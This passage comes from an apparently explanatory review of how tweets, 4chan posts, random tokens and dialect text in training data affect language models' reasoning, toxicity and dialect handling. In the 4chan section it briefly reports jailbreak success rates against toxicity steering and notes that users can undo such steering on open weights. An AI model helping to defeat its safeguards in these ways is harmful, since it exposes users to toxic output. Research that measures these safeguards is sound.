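The average loss on ARC relative to the control was 7.5 points, half of Llama's loss. Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four models, lost 3.9 points on ARC and less than one on RULER. When junk was defined by content, the three Qwen models lost between 0.3 and 2.6 points on ARC. Xing and colleagues also retrained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters on engagement junk. Its ARC score without written reasoning fell from 57.8 to 52.7, but they report no control, so some of the drop may be due to retraining in general.

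The damage also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At a tenth of the usual rate, Llama 3 8B scored 87.6 on RULER after training on engagement junk and 91.9 after training on the control tweets. At ten times the usual rate, it scored 11.6 and 40.3 respectively, so a badly chosen learning rate can do more harm than a bad choice of tweets.

### Attempts at repair

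Xing and colleagues tried several ways to restore Llama 3 8B after training it on pure engagement junk. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers increased its errors. Criticism from GPT-4o-mini worked better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the base model did. But GPT-4o-mini also pointed out errors of fact and logic, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model could still reason as well on its own.

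More training brought only a partial recovery. The researchers fine-tuned the model on up to 50,000 Alpaca examples, which together had 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In separate runs, they continued its pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. The best results were still 17.3 points below the base model on ARC with reasoning and 9 points below it on RULER.

The researchers conclude that the model had deeply absorbed the damage, but their remedies were poorly suited to the reasoning test. Training on C4 had lowered an undamaged model's score on that test by 10.6 points, so it was unlikely to raise a damaged model's score. Alpaca's answers are mostly short and contain little written reasoning. Fine-tuning did work well on RULER, a task that suited it. The model scored 29.6 just after training on the junk tweets, and fine-tuning on the standard 5,000 examples brought the score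 back to about 71. Nobody tried fine-tuning on worked solutions, the obvious remedy for skipped reasoning.

### How others received the study

The study attracted a lot of press coverage. Fortune (2025) reported that junk posts had weakened models' reasoning and brought out their darkest traits. The evidence for the second claim, from a personality questionnaire, is much weaker. Llama 3 8B's score for psychopathy rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control tweets. Qwen2.5 7B's score barely changed (0.5 to 1.1), and Qwen3 4B's fell from 21.5 to 2.1.

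The Decoder, an AI news site, emphasised that the lost performance did not return after retraining, which is true of the remedies the researchers tried. The 2026 Conference on Language Modeling accepted the paper, according to the university news article *AI models can get brain rot, too* (Texas A&M Stories, 2026). No independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, so the most useful checks so far are those Xing and colleagues added themselves.

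The revised paper is more cautious than the headlines were. It says that its junk shares are proportions of the data used to update an already trained model, not estimates of how much junk the web contains, and that the results may not apply to other platforms such as Reddit, where posts are often longer and more argumentative. Only 2.8% of the tweets the researchers collected passed the popularity threshold. They did not test the effect of including tweets as a small part of pretraining data, which is the decision most developers face.

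### Toxic posts in pretraining

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained models with one billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan's politics board, which they treated as almost entirely toxic. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models at each share.

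General ability hardly changed, with the average score over eight tasks staying between 51% and 52% at every share of 4chan posts. The researchers also compared models on MMLU's exam questions after the same total number of training tokens. Accuracy rose steadily from 31.2% with no 4chan posts to 32.8% when a fifth of the data came from 4chan, then fell to 31.4% at the highest share.

Li and colleagues suggest that the posts may have helped by adding linguistic variety, but the rise of 1.6 points is too small to establish that. The absence of harm is more informative, because at equal token counts the model with 20% 4chan data was trained on about a fifth less C4. The posts were apparently not much worse than C4 for learning what the tests measure, although a modest loss might not show up on tests where small models score little better than chance.

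The main finding was about toxicity itself. As the 4chan share increased, the untreated models wrote more toxic text, but up to a point it became easier to make them stop. Li and colleagues explain this with the way a neural network stores concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the network's internal space of numbers. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They measured the overlap of concept i as

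E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length one. A value of 0 means that the concept is perpendicular to all the others, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another. If toxicity overlaps with unrelated concepts, suppressing it also disturbs them.

The researchers first tested the idea on tiny networks that had to fit 12 artificial concepts into four dimensions. Concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap fell sharply as they added examples. Common concepts had an overlap of about 0.8.

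In the larger models, the researchers tested how well the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words, distinguished toxic from harmless sentences. They did this by training a simple classifier on each head's output. With 25% 4chan in the training data, average accuracy was about one percentage point higher than with none. The gain was larger for the few heads whose classifiers were most accurate.

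A method called inference-time intervention uses those heads, shifting the output of the best 30 away from the toxic direction while the model writes. The table compares models trained with and without 4chan, using two sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies. The Perspective service rates toxicity from 0 to 100. Loss is measured on ordinary web text, and a rise after treatment means the model has become worse at predicting that text. DPO is a common form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers.

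| Pretraining text | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak intervention | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong intervention | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak intervention | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong intervention | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
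| 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

With weak intervention, the 4chan model was less toxic than the C4 model on both sets of prompts, at almost the same loss. Strong intervention nearly removed toxic replies to the ToxiGen prompts but raised the model's perplexity from about 14 to 25. The 4chan model was also less toxic after DPO, which matters because DPO doesn't depend on steering particular heads. After ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, its advantage was only slight (37.6 against 39.3 on ToxiGen).

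A share of about 10% gave the best results with intervention. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4 model. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment, since it may differ for larger models.

The researchers overstate their result when they call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text. A model trained on 4chan is worse without the intervention, and users can undo the intervention if the model's weights are public. The researchers also tested prompts designed to defeat safeguards. After strong intervention, these prompts succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the C4 model, but with 200 prompts a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

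The study fits the earlier finding that toxicity filters make models worse at recognising toxic text. It doesn't isolate informality, because 4chan posts are also abusive and mostly political. A third group of models trained on polite forum posts would have shown whether any effects on general ability came from casual style. The gain in control presumably comes from the toxicity, since a model needs examples of a concept to learn to distinguish it from other concepts.

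### Random tokens in pretraining

Ru and colleagues, who found the small rise in loss used earlier to check the scaling laws, studied the effect of adding random tokens to training data. They trained 124-million-parameter copies of GPT-2, an early language model, on OpenWebText, an eight-billion-token collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They added enough random tokens to make up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data, and made about 100 tokens more frequent than the rest to imitate the garbled pages that web crawlers collect.

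With 5% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only 0.2%. The gap was even smaller between models that had processed the same amount of clean text. In a larger model with 774 million parameters, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83 after 100,000 training steps.

Long training probably limited the harm from the random tokens. Each of the smaller models processed about 197 billion tokens, or 25 passes over the clean collection. At 20% noise, the same total still allowed about 20 passes. The noise therefore replaced repeats of text already used many times in training, which is a much smaller loss than removing a fifth of a collection that would be used only once.

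Ru and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Let p_c and p_n be the typical probabilities that a model trained on clean text gives to the correct next token in clean text and in noise. Suppose it must give up k units of probability on clean text to gain one unit on noise. If the share of noise, α, satisfies

α ≤ k·p_n / (p_c + k·p_n),

then learning the noise never pays, and the best model for the mixture is the same as the best model for clean text. Random tokens have almost no pattern to learn, so k is very large. In the experiments, the loss on the noise itself fell very slowly, as this account predicts.

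The proof assumes that clean text and noise never begin the same way, so a model can always tell which one it is reading. This is also why mixing noise into the training data does so little harm to an ideal model. The assumption is reasonable for garbled pages but not for informal text, since a forum post and a newspaper column can open with the same words. The proof therefore doesn't show that informal text is equally harmless, and it doesn't account for anything useful a model might learn from informal text.

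The researchers measured task accuracy by freezing the models and training small classifiers on their output. Three of the four tasks were to classify reviews by sentiment, and the fourth was to classify newsgroup posts by topic.

| Added noise | Average accuracy, linear classifier | Average accuracy, small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| 1% random | 71.3 | 71.6 |
| 5% random | 71.1 | 70.9 |
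| 20% random | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.8 | 71.1 |

Uniformly random tokens had no visible effect on accuracy in any proportion. Accuracy fell only with what the researchers call Gaussian noise, in which nearly all the tokens came from a narrow band of about 2,000 in the vocabulary. The model trained with this noise had a lower loss on clean text than the one with 5% random noise, but its accuracy with a linear classifier was about 1.4 points below the clean model's. Ru and colleagues take this as a warning that a low loss doesn't guarantee good task performance, but the evidence is weak because the decline disappeared with the other type of classifier.

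The most surprising result was that models trained with random noise predicted arXiv papers and Wikipedia articles, which came from outside the training collection, better than the model trained on clean text alone. The researchers point to image recognition, where adding pictures of pure noise has also made models more robust, and say that the result needs more study. Alternatively, the noisy models may have specialised less in OpenWebText because they made fewer passes over it. Nobody has tested either explanation, and neither would mean that random characters can replace varied human writing.

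### Dose, stage and kind of fault

| | Brain Rot | 4chan | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Update to a finished model | Pretraining | Pretraining |
| Largest share of bad text | 100% | 25% | 20% |
| Largest amount of bad text | 1.2 million tokens | About 5.6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Main fault | Short, attention-seeking posts | Abuse | Corruption |
| Effect on general tasks | Large losses in some models | No clear change | No clear change |

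The amount of bad text can't explain these results, because the largest amount of 4chan text was more than 4,000 times the amount of tweets in the Brain Rot experiments, yet it left general ability intact. The share of bad text in the training data and the stage at which it is used are more plausible causes. In pretraining, the bad text is mixed with ordinary text, which stops the model from adapting to the bad text alone. When a finished model is trained further on only tweets, only a short round of fine-tuning afterwards counteracts them. The SMILE experiments also fit this account, since models whose training ended with posts did best on posts.

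In the Brain Rot mixtures, a 20% share of better tweets prevented the loss from junk content, and a 20% share of engagement junk did hardly more harm than the control tweets. A developer who wants to update a chatbot with recent posts should therefore mix them with longer and more varied text, and use a low learning rate. The same evidence gives little reason to remove posts that make up a few percent of a pretraining mixture.

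The three faults also call for different treatment. A model learns nothing from random tokens, so a developer can delete them with no loss except perhaps a little robustness. A small share of abusive text may be worth keeping as an example of what to avoid, if the developer will later train the model not to produce it. Short posts give the model less practice with long context and written reasoning, but other documents in the mixture can supply it.

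## Evidence from other languages and from dialects

Nearly all the experiments described so far used English, which has so much web text that developers can throw most of it away. Developers working in Basque have far less to choose from. In Arabic, people write news and books in a standard form that differs greatly from what they speak and post. Experiments in such languages suggest that adding varied text helps more than adding more of the same kind, and that models do best on text like their training data. They give less support to the idea that informal style itself helps. In Québec French, models learned more regional expressions from formal text than from forum posts.

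### French: Wikipedia against the web

Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) trained CamemBERT, a French version of RoBERTa with 110 million parameters, on 138 gigabytes of French web pages. The pages came from OSCAR, a collection taken from Common Crawl and filtered only by language. They also trained copies on three collections of 4 gigabytes each: the French Wikipedia, a random sample of OSCAR, and a random sample of CCNet, which had been filtered to keep the third of web pages most like Wikipedia. Every copy trained for the same number of steps, so those with 4 gigabytes went through their text about 400 times.

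| Pretraining text | Sentence structure, four collections | Sentence structure, speech only | Finding names | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 4 GB | 88.75 | 79.61 | 89.86 | 78.32 |
| CCNet, 4 GB | 90.04 | 82.09 | 90.46 | 82.06 |
| OSCAR, 4 GB | 89.87 | 81.97 | 90.65 | 81.88 |
| OSCAR, 138 GB | 89.88 | 81.18 | 91.55 | 81.55 |

The model identifies which word depends on which in the sentence structure tests, and whether one sentence follows from another in the inference test.

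At equal size, both samples of web pages beat Wikipedia on every measure. The gap was widest on transcribed speech and on inference, where the questions draw on many genres of speech and writing. On a collection of blogs, news, reviews and wiki pages, OSCAR led by only half a point in analysing sentence structure. Using 34 times as much web text clearly helped only with finding names, perhaps because a larger collection contains more of them. Martin and colleagues pretrained each model once, so the small differences between the three web models mean little.

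The CCNet result suggests that casual style did not cause the web's advantage. CCNet's filter favoured prose like Wikipedia's and removed many short, noisy documents, but its sample did as well as OSCAR's. Both samples covered far more subjects and genres than an encyclopedia does, which more likely explains the advantage. The researchers did not measure how much informal writing either sample contained.

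Their finding that 4 gigabytes of text is enough applies to small models that are fine-tuned for each task. Later developers still chose to use more. *CamemBERT 2.0* (2024) describes a successor trained on 275 billion tokens, up from 32 billion. Most of the text was filtered web text, and the developers repeated Wikipedia ten times.

### Basque: clean news against flawed crawls

In *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?*, Artetxe, Aldabe and colleagues (2022) compared human judgements of text quality with task scores. They built a Basque collection, EusCrawl, by choosing 33 websites by hand, mostly news outlets, and writing a separate program to extract clean text from each. Native speakers judged 100 documents each from EusCrawl and two multilingual crawls, CC-100 and mC4, without knowing which collection each came from. The researchers also trained a RoBERTa model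 on each collection and on the Basque Wikipedia.

| Pretraining text | Tokens | Documents judged high quality | Average of five tasks | Average without stance detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EusCrawl | 423 million | 66% | 66.5 | 68.8 |
| CC-100 | 416 million | Under 33% | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| mC4 | 1,004 million | Under 33% | 67.2 | 69.2 |
| Wikipedia | 66 million | Not judged | 58.9 | 60.4 |

EusCrawl had at least twice the share of good documents but no advantage on the tasks. Its small deficit comes mostly from stance detection, where scores varied widely between rounds of fine-tuning, with standard deviations of 3.5 to 5.2 points. Without that task, the scores for the three larger collections are within half a point of each other.

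The judges faulted the crawls mainly for gaps in the text, leftover page debris, and automatically generated or empty content. The study therefore shows that a model can tolerate a good deal of corrupted and uninformative text, but it provides little evidence about slang. Artetxe and colleagues also point out that the crawls probably covered a wider range of writing than EusCrawl, which may have made up for their faults. EusCrawl did worst of the three on the two tasks made of tweets (sentiment and stance) and best on finding names. Wikipedia's poor result is harder to interpret than the French one, because the Basque Wikipedia was both narrower and much smaller than the other collections.

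None of the five tasks required the models to write, and the researchers warn that quality may matter more for tasks that do. *Latxa* (2024) reports that the developers of a later Basque model still put quality ahead of quantity. They updated EusCrawl and added Wikipedia, books and a newspaper archive, but they also kept text from several web crawls.

### Arabic: tweets against standard text

*ARBERT & MARBERT* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi, 2021) presents two models of about 160 million parameters each. ARBERT trained on 61 gigabytes of news, books, Wikipedia and web pages, nearly all in Modern Standard Arabic. MARBERT trained on a billion tweets (128 gigabytes) in a mixture of standard Arabic and many dialects, and for about twice as many steps.

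| Test | ARBERT | MARBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| Finding names in newswire | 90.1 | 87.8 |
| Finding names in broadcast news | 96.2 | 79.1 |
| Identifying emotions | 67.7 | 75.8 |
| Identifying the country of a dialect | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| Identifying the topic of a news article | 86.9 | 85.3 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 67.9 | 58.5 |

ARBERT and MARBERT each did better on the kind of text they were trained on, even when the task was the same. MARBERT had twice as much training text, but this did not make up for the mismatch on news. The exact size of the gap on broadcast news is doubtful, since scores on that test were erratic (a multilingual model scored 54). Averaged over the benchmark's six groups of tasks, the models were practically level, with 76.07 for ARBERT and 75.99 for MARBERT, so the choice between them depends on the intended use.

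MARBERT's weakness in question answering probably comes from the short length of tweets as well as their style. Its billion tweets contained 15.6 billion tokens, or about 16 each, so it had little training on long passages. Its training data also excluded Wikipedia, the source of some of the questions.

Abdul-Mageed and colleagues then trained MARBERT further on ARBERT's text and additional news, in sequences of up to 512 tokens instead of 128. The question-answering score in the table rose from 58.5 to 72.5, and the benchmark average rose to 77.40, the best of any model they tested. On the development sets, which are used to choose between versions of a model, the score for tasks such as detecting irony and hate speech fell from 68.4 to 66.3. None of the English SMILE runs finished on C4, whereas this model went from tweets to edited text and kept most of its performance on tweets. The extra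 training changed the kind of text, the sequence length and the total amount of text, so these results don't show that standard Arabic alone caused the improvement.

### Separating the variety of Arabic from the amount

Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay of Variant, Size, and Task Type*, ran a more controlled comparison with their CAMeLBERT models. They trained one model each on standard, dialectal and classical Arabic, one on all three together, and others on smaller samples of the standard text. All the models had the same tokenizer and trained for the same number of steps.

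| Pretraining text | Size | Standard tests | Dialect tests | Classical poetry test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 107 GB | 83.4 | 74.2 | 79.7 |
| Standard, half | 54 GB | 83.0 | 74.0 | 79.9 |
| Standard, one sixteenth | 6 GB | 82.3 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| Dialectal | 54 GB | 80.1 | 72.9 | 79.6 |
| Classical | 6 GB | 75.7 | 72.1 | 80.9 |
| All three | 167 GB | 82.1 | 74.4 | 79.8 |

The amount of text made little difference. Cutting the standard Arabic collection to a sixteenth of its size lowered the average score over all twelve tests by only 0.6 points. Inoue and colleagues conclude that a match between the pretraining text and the task matters more than size. The results on identifying a poem's metre support this conclusion, because the model pretrained on 6 gigabytes of classical Arabic did better than the one pretrained on 107 gigabytes of standard Arabic.

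The dialect tests support that conclusion less well. When both models were trained on 54 gigabytes of text, the one trained on standard text beat the one trained on dialects by 1.1 points on these tests. Even a model trained on 6 gigabytes of standard text beat the dialect model. Most of the gap comes from one test, in which the model names the country a dialect comes from. Without that test, the model trained on the full set of standard text and the dialect model are within 0.4 points of each other, which still shows no advantage for dialect text.

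The labels "standard" and "dialectal" probably exaggerate how different the collections were. The standard collection lacked only 1.1% of the words in the dialect tests, and the dialectal one lacked 0.9%. The standard collection included unfiltered web pages, which may well have contained some dialect. Models with a higher share of missing words tended to score lower, with an average correlation of −0.82. Shared vocabulary is therefore a better guide than the name of a dialect or register to whether training text suits a task, as Dai and colleagues also found for English.

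Four of the six "standard" tests consist of tweets, which a classifier labelled as mostly standard Arabic. The model trained on standard text beat the dialect model on all four, scoring 72.1 against 68.4 on one sentiment test. The dialect model's training text contained telephone conversations, online comments and tweets, so casual training text did not by itself help with casual test text in another variety.

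Combining all three kinds of text raised the dialect average by 0.2 points over standard text alone and lowered the standard average by 1.3. The number of training steps was fixed, so the added text replaced some of the standard Arabic. The scaling laws predict a small loss like this when informal text replaces edited text, but the drop could also be due to chance, since each mixture had only one pretraining run.

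### Imitating a dialect with spelling errors

Many dialects have almost no text to train on. Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, tried adding artificial typing errors to standard-language text instead. Their program picks 10% to 15% of the words in a sentence, then deletes, replaces or inserts one random letter in each. Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, added a fourth change, swapping two neighbouring letters, and altered up to 100% of the words.

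An example from Srivastava and Chiang's test data shows why this might help. The German for "Is it going to be sunny today?" is "Wird es heute sonnig?", and the Swiss German is "Isches hüt sunnig?". A model that sorts requests by purpose could recognise a question about the weather from the word for "sunny". But the German tokenizer splits "sonnig" into "sonn" and "ig", and "sunnig" into "sun" and "nig". Changing one vowel changes both tokens, so the model may miss the connection between the two words.

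With noise, the model also trains on copies such as "Wrd es heute sonnnig?", still labelled as a question about the weather. The program would rarely produce "sunnig", because it would have to choose replacement (one chance in four), the second of six letters, and "u" from an alphabet of 30, which happens about once in 720 alterations of the word. So the model must instead learn that a word with an unfamiliar spelling can have the same role in a sentence. Unlike the random tokens that Ru and colleagues added to pretraining data, this noise leaves the rest of the sentence and its meaning intact.

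Aepli and Sennrich tested the method on labelling parts of speech in Swiss German. They fine-tuned a German version of BERT on labelled standard German, with and without noise. In some runs, they first continued its pretraining on either German news or Swiss German web text.

| Continued pretraining | Accuracy after clean fine-tuning | Accuracy after noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 72.8 |
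| Standard German news | 52.1 | 71.1 |
| Swiss German web text | 72.1 | 82.1 |

Artificial errors helped as much as real dialect text, and using both helped considerably more. Adding more standard German barely helped. The model trained without noise tended to label unfamiliar words as names or foreign words. For example, it labelled the Swiss German article "d" as foreign because "d" occurred in the German training data only in French text. The model trained with noise relied more on the surrounding words and usually labelled such articles correctly.

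Unlike noise, real dialect text probably teaches the model the dialect's own words. *We're Calling an Intervention* (2024) reports that BERT adapts better to new words and meanings during fine-tuning than to unconventional spellings. If so, noise trains BERT on unconventional spellings, which are harder for it to learn from examples, and this would explain why the two kinds of training worked so well together.

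Srivastava and Chiang's strongest setting raised accuracy in recognising the purpose of a request from 74.9% to 95.3% in Swiss German and from 59.5% to 90.5% in the German dialect of South Tyrol. Accuracy in standard German rose slightly, from 98.2% to 99.0%.

The method failed on two other tasks. A model trained on Romanian news scored 85.7% at classifying Moldovan news by topic without noise, and none of the eight noise settings matched that. Noise also brought no overall gain in judging the sentiment of Latin American tweets after training on tweets from Spain. These tasks depend less on a few key words, and the regional differences lie more in word choice, which typing errors can't reproduce. They can't turn "Alarm" into "Wecker", another German word for an alarm, for example. However, Aepli and Sennrich found a gain of 1.4 points on the same Moldovan news with a multilingual model and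 less noise.

The benefit of noise also depends on how closely the languages are related. Noise in Finnish training data raised accuracy on Karelian, a close relative, from 72.4% to 79.2%, but noise in German training data lowered accuracy on Old French, which is more distantly related to German, from 44.1% to 38.3%.

### Spelling noise in larger models

The same technique also helps models with billions of parameters, but by less. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, on German, Italian and Arabic web pages from mC4. In the noisy version, they left half of the documents unchanged and added errors to the rest at varying rates. They then froze the model, trained simple classifiers on its output using standard-language examples, and tested the classifiers on dialects. The table averages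 the results of their three tasks for each language.

| Dialects | Original model | After clean web text | After web text with spelling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 39.5 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Italian | 46.7 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Arabic | 59.6 | 63.3 | 63.2 |

Noisy training raised the average over all nine tasks by 4.3 points, but clean web text alone raised it by 2.8. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from giving the model more text in the standard language (and any dialect those pages contained). Noise clearly helped only with the German dialects, which in these tests differ from the standard mainly in spelling. It added nothing for the Arabic dialects, which also differ in vocabulary and word forms.

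A partial repeat with Qwen2 7B, which had seen more languages in its original training, gave similar results on most tasks. However, the original Qwen2 model remained the best at finding names in German and Arabic dialects. A developer using a newer multilingual model may therefore gain less from this kind of training.

### Adapting current models with real text

In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) compared training on formal and informal text from the same region. They adapted nine models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to Québec French. All but one of the runs used 30 million tokens. The formal text came from older literature, Wikipedia articles about Québec and a newspaper. The informal text came mostly from web forums, with some social media, YouTube comments and transcribed speech. In the main test, a model had to pick the meaning of a regional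 expression from ten definitions.

Training on informal text alone lowered scores on Québec expressions by about four points on average, with drops in eight of the nine models. Formal text did better than informal text by 5.3 points on average. The researchers tried several mixtures on CroissantLLM, a small bilingual model that had gained the most from formal text.

| Training text for CroissantLLM | Score on Québec expressions |
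|---|---|
| None (original model) | 27.5 |
| Formal only | 35.7 |
| 75% formal, 25% informal | 33.9 |
| Half and half | 33.7 |
| 25% formal, 75% informal | 32.2 |
| Informal only | 28.2 |
| Half and half, twice as many tokens | 33.8 |

The benefit came from literature, not from formal writing in general. With the total held at 30 million tokens, removing literature from the full collection cut the score from 33.7 to 28.3, while removing Wikipedia barely changed it (33.8). Removing the forums and social media raised it slightly, to 34.9. Khan and colleagues suggest that the traditional expressions in the test appear in older books but may be rare in modern posts. Training on forum text might well help more on a test of current Québec slang.

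Informal training also raised the scores of all nine models on a matching test of standard French expressions, by five points on average. Khan and colleagues warn that this gain could mislead developers who check a dialect model only on standard French. It is also one of the few results in which informal text improved scores on a test of the standard language. Perhaps the models improved because posts on Québec forums contain many everyday expressions common to all French speakers, but the researchers did not test this.

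CroissantLLM's score on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 56.2 to 37.7 after training on formal text and to 38.9 after training on informal text. The test has only 178 questions, but the drop is too large to ignore. Replacing half of a mixed training set with ordinary French text raised the score from 40.8 to 50.1 without reducing the gain on Québec expressions. Larger models had less to gain. After training on formal text, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B scored slightly lower on Québec expressions than before. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and used little text, so training more weights on more text might still help such models.

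Results on African languages look more favourable to informal text. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that continued pretraining on African social media text improved an existing multilingual model in every language and dataset tested. However, the tests were subjective tasks from the same domain as the training text. The result is encouraging for tools that analyse social media posts in these languages, but it doesn't show whether the model also improved on news text.

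### Informality, variety or a match with the test

| Comparison | What changed most | What the result mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| French Wikipedia and web samples | Range of subjects and genres | Variety of sources |
| Basque news and web crawls | Cleanliness and range | Tolerance of corrupted text |
| Arabic tweets and standard text | Platform, dialect and length | Match with the test |
| CAMeLBERT | Variety of Arabic, then amount | Match in vocabulary |
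| Artificial spelling errors | Spelling alone | One feature of dialect and informal writing |
| Québec formal and informal text | Genre and age of the text | Match in vocabulary |
| African social media text | Addition of social media posts | Match with the test |

The spelling experiments come closest to isolating a feature of informal writing, since they changed nothing else in the sentences. They show that unedited spelling can help a model cope with related dialects. Random errors in edited text also provided this benefit, so a developer may not need real posts to get it.

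A direct test of informality would keep the dialect and subjects the same and change only how carefully people wrote. The International Corpus of English could supply the text, since it has a million words of speech and writing from each of more than 25 regions, sampled by the same rules. *DiaLLM* (2026) describes using continued pretraining on this corpus to adapt three current models to regional English. Training one model on the corpus's conversations and another on its published writing would separate dialect from register far better than comparing tweets with newspapers, though the subjects would still differ.

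## What large models in use can tell us

Most people use models far larger than those in the experiments above, and outsiders can't vary their training data. They can only study what the developers disclose and how the finished models behave. In 2022, Google presented two large models whose training text was about half conversation, so a model can be capable even when much of its training text is informal. Recent models still lose accuracy when a question is misspelled or worded in a dialect. Neither fact shows how much informal training text helps.

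### Google's conversational mixtures

Google built LaMDA, a family of models with up to 137 billion parameters, for conversation. Half of its 1.56 trillion words of pretraining text was dialogue from public forums (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). C4, the English Wikipedia and programming sites supplied 12.5% each, and other web pages supplied the rest. The developers chose these shares to make the model more robust in dialogue while keeping other abilities, such as writing code. They left the effect on other language tasks to future work, so the paper doesn't show how forum text affects general ability.

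LaMDA's training data included 1.12 billion dialogues of about 12 messages each, so the model learned from whole exchanges rather than isolated posts. If the 50% is a share of words, the average dialogue was about 700 words long.

Another Google model offers slightly better evidence that conversation is useful. *GLaM* (2021) weighted each source partly by how well it performed in a smaller model. Social media conversations got 28% of the mixture, filtered web pages 42%, books 20%, Wikipedia 6% and news 2%, which leaves at most 2% for forums. The dataset had 174 billion tokens of conversation and 650 billion of news, so training sampled each token of conversation about 50 times as often as each token of news. However, weights chosen using a small model may not be the best ones for a large model.

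PaLM, which Google presented in 2022, was a general model with 540 billion parameters, not a chatbot. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023) quotes the PaLM developers' list of data sources, which includes social media conversations, web pages, books, Wikipedia, news and code. According to Bashlovkina and colleagues, social media supplied half of the data. PaLM was one of the strongest models of its time, but nobody can tell whether less conversation would have made it stronger without a second PaLM trained on a different mixture.

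### What developers disclose now

Google gave fewer details about PaLM 2 in 2023. As Soldaini and colleagues noted, it mentioned conversational data as one of five kinds of text but named no sources and gave no total size.

Since August 2025, European law has required developers who release a new general-purpose model in the European Union to publish a summary of its training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Enforcement began in August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* has since found 80 summaries and criticises them for vague and incomplete information.

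Companies that own social platforms do name them as sources of training data. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Muse Spark model lists publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook. Meta had announced a year earlier that it would train on European users' public posts and comments, according to Fortune's *European users’ public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025). SpacexAI, formerly xAI, lists posts from X in its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and says it excludes data from users who have opted out.

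Neither OpenAI nor Google names a social platform in its public summary of training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and mentions "community and general-interest sites". Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes its web sources as educational, governmental, legal and research sites. Google also trains on users' chats with its Gemini apps. Either company may still use a lot of forum text, since Common Crawl contains plenty.

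None of the four companies gives the share of its training data that came from each source. The official template has no field for it, and total size is reported only in very broad bands. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the top band, more than 10 trillion tokens, includes both Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with three billion parameters. Grok's summary would be the same whether posts made up 1% or 40% of its training text.

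Meta also explains on its transparency pages why it uses posts. It says that public and licensed data provide the breadth and quality that general intelligence requires, while public content from its own products makes models aware of context and helps them behave as people expect. Meta's stated reason for using posts is therefore that they help models suit users, not that they help models generalise across kinds of language.

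### Reddit's licences

A licence to use posts can have purposes other than training, so developers' willingness to pay for one doesn't necessarily show that posts are valuable training data. OpenAI notes that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content to users, as well as access to material that isn't public.

Access to Reddit is also becoming less certain. International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered July reports that Reddit would not extend its agreement letting Google train on its content. Reddit then announced no new data licences with its quarterly results, and its shares fell 21%, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). In October, Vargas's *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (2026) reported that the company would test showing its pages only to logged-in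 users, partly to stop AI companies from scraping them. OpenAI says its crawler is not designed to reach password-protected pages, so a login requirement would probably keep it out.

### The same question in a dialect

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses a paired test, in which a model gets the same question in standard English and in a dialect. The questions came from three sets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from Google users), SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU. Software reworded the questions using documented grammar rules, for example turning "She is always studying" into "She always studying". The answers and any supporting passages stayed in standard English. The table shows accuracy in standard English and the change in points for three of the six dialects tested.

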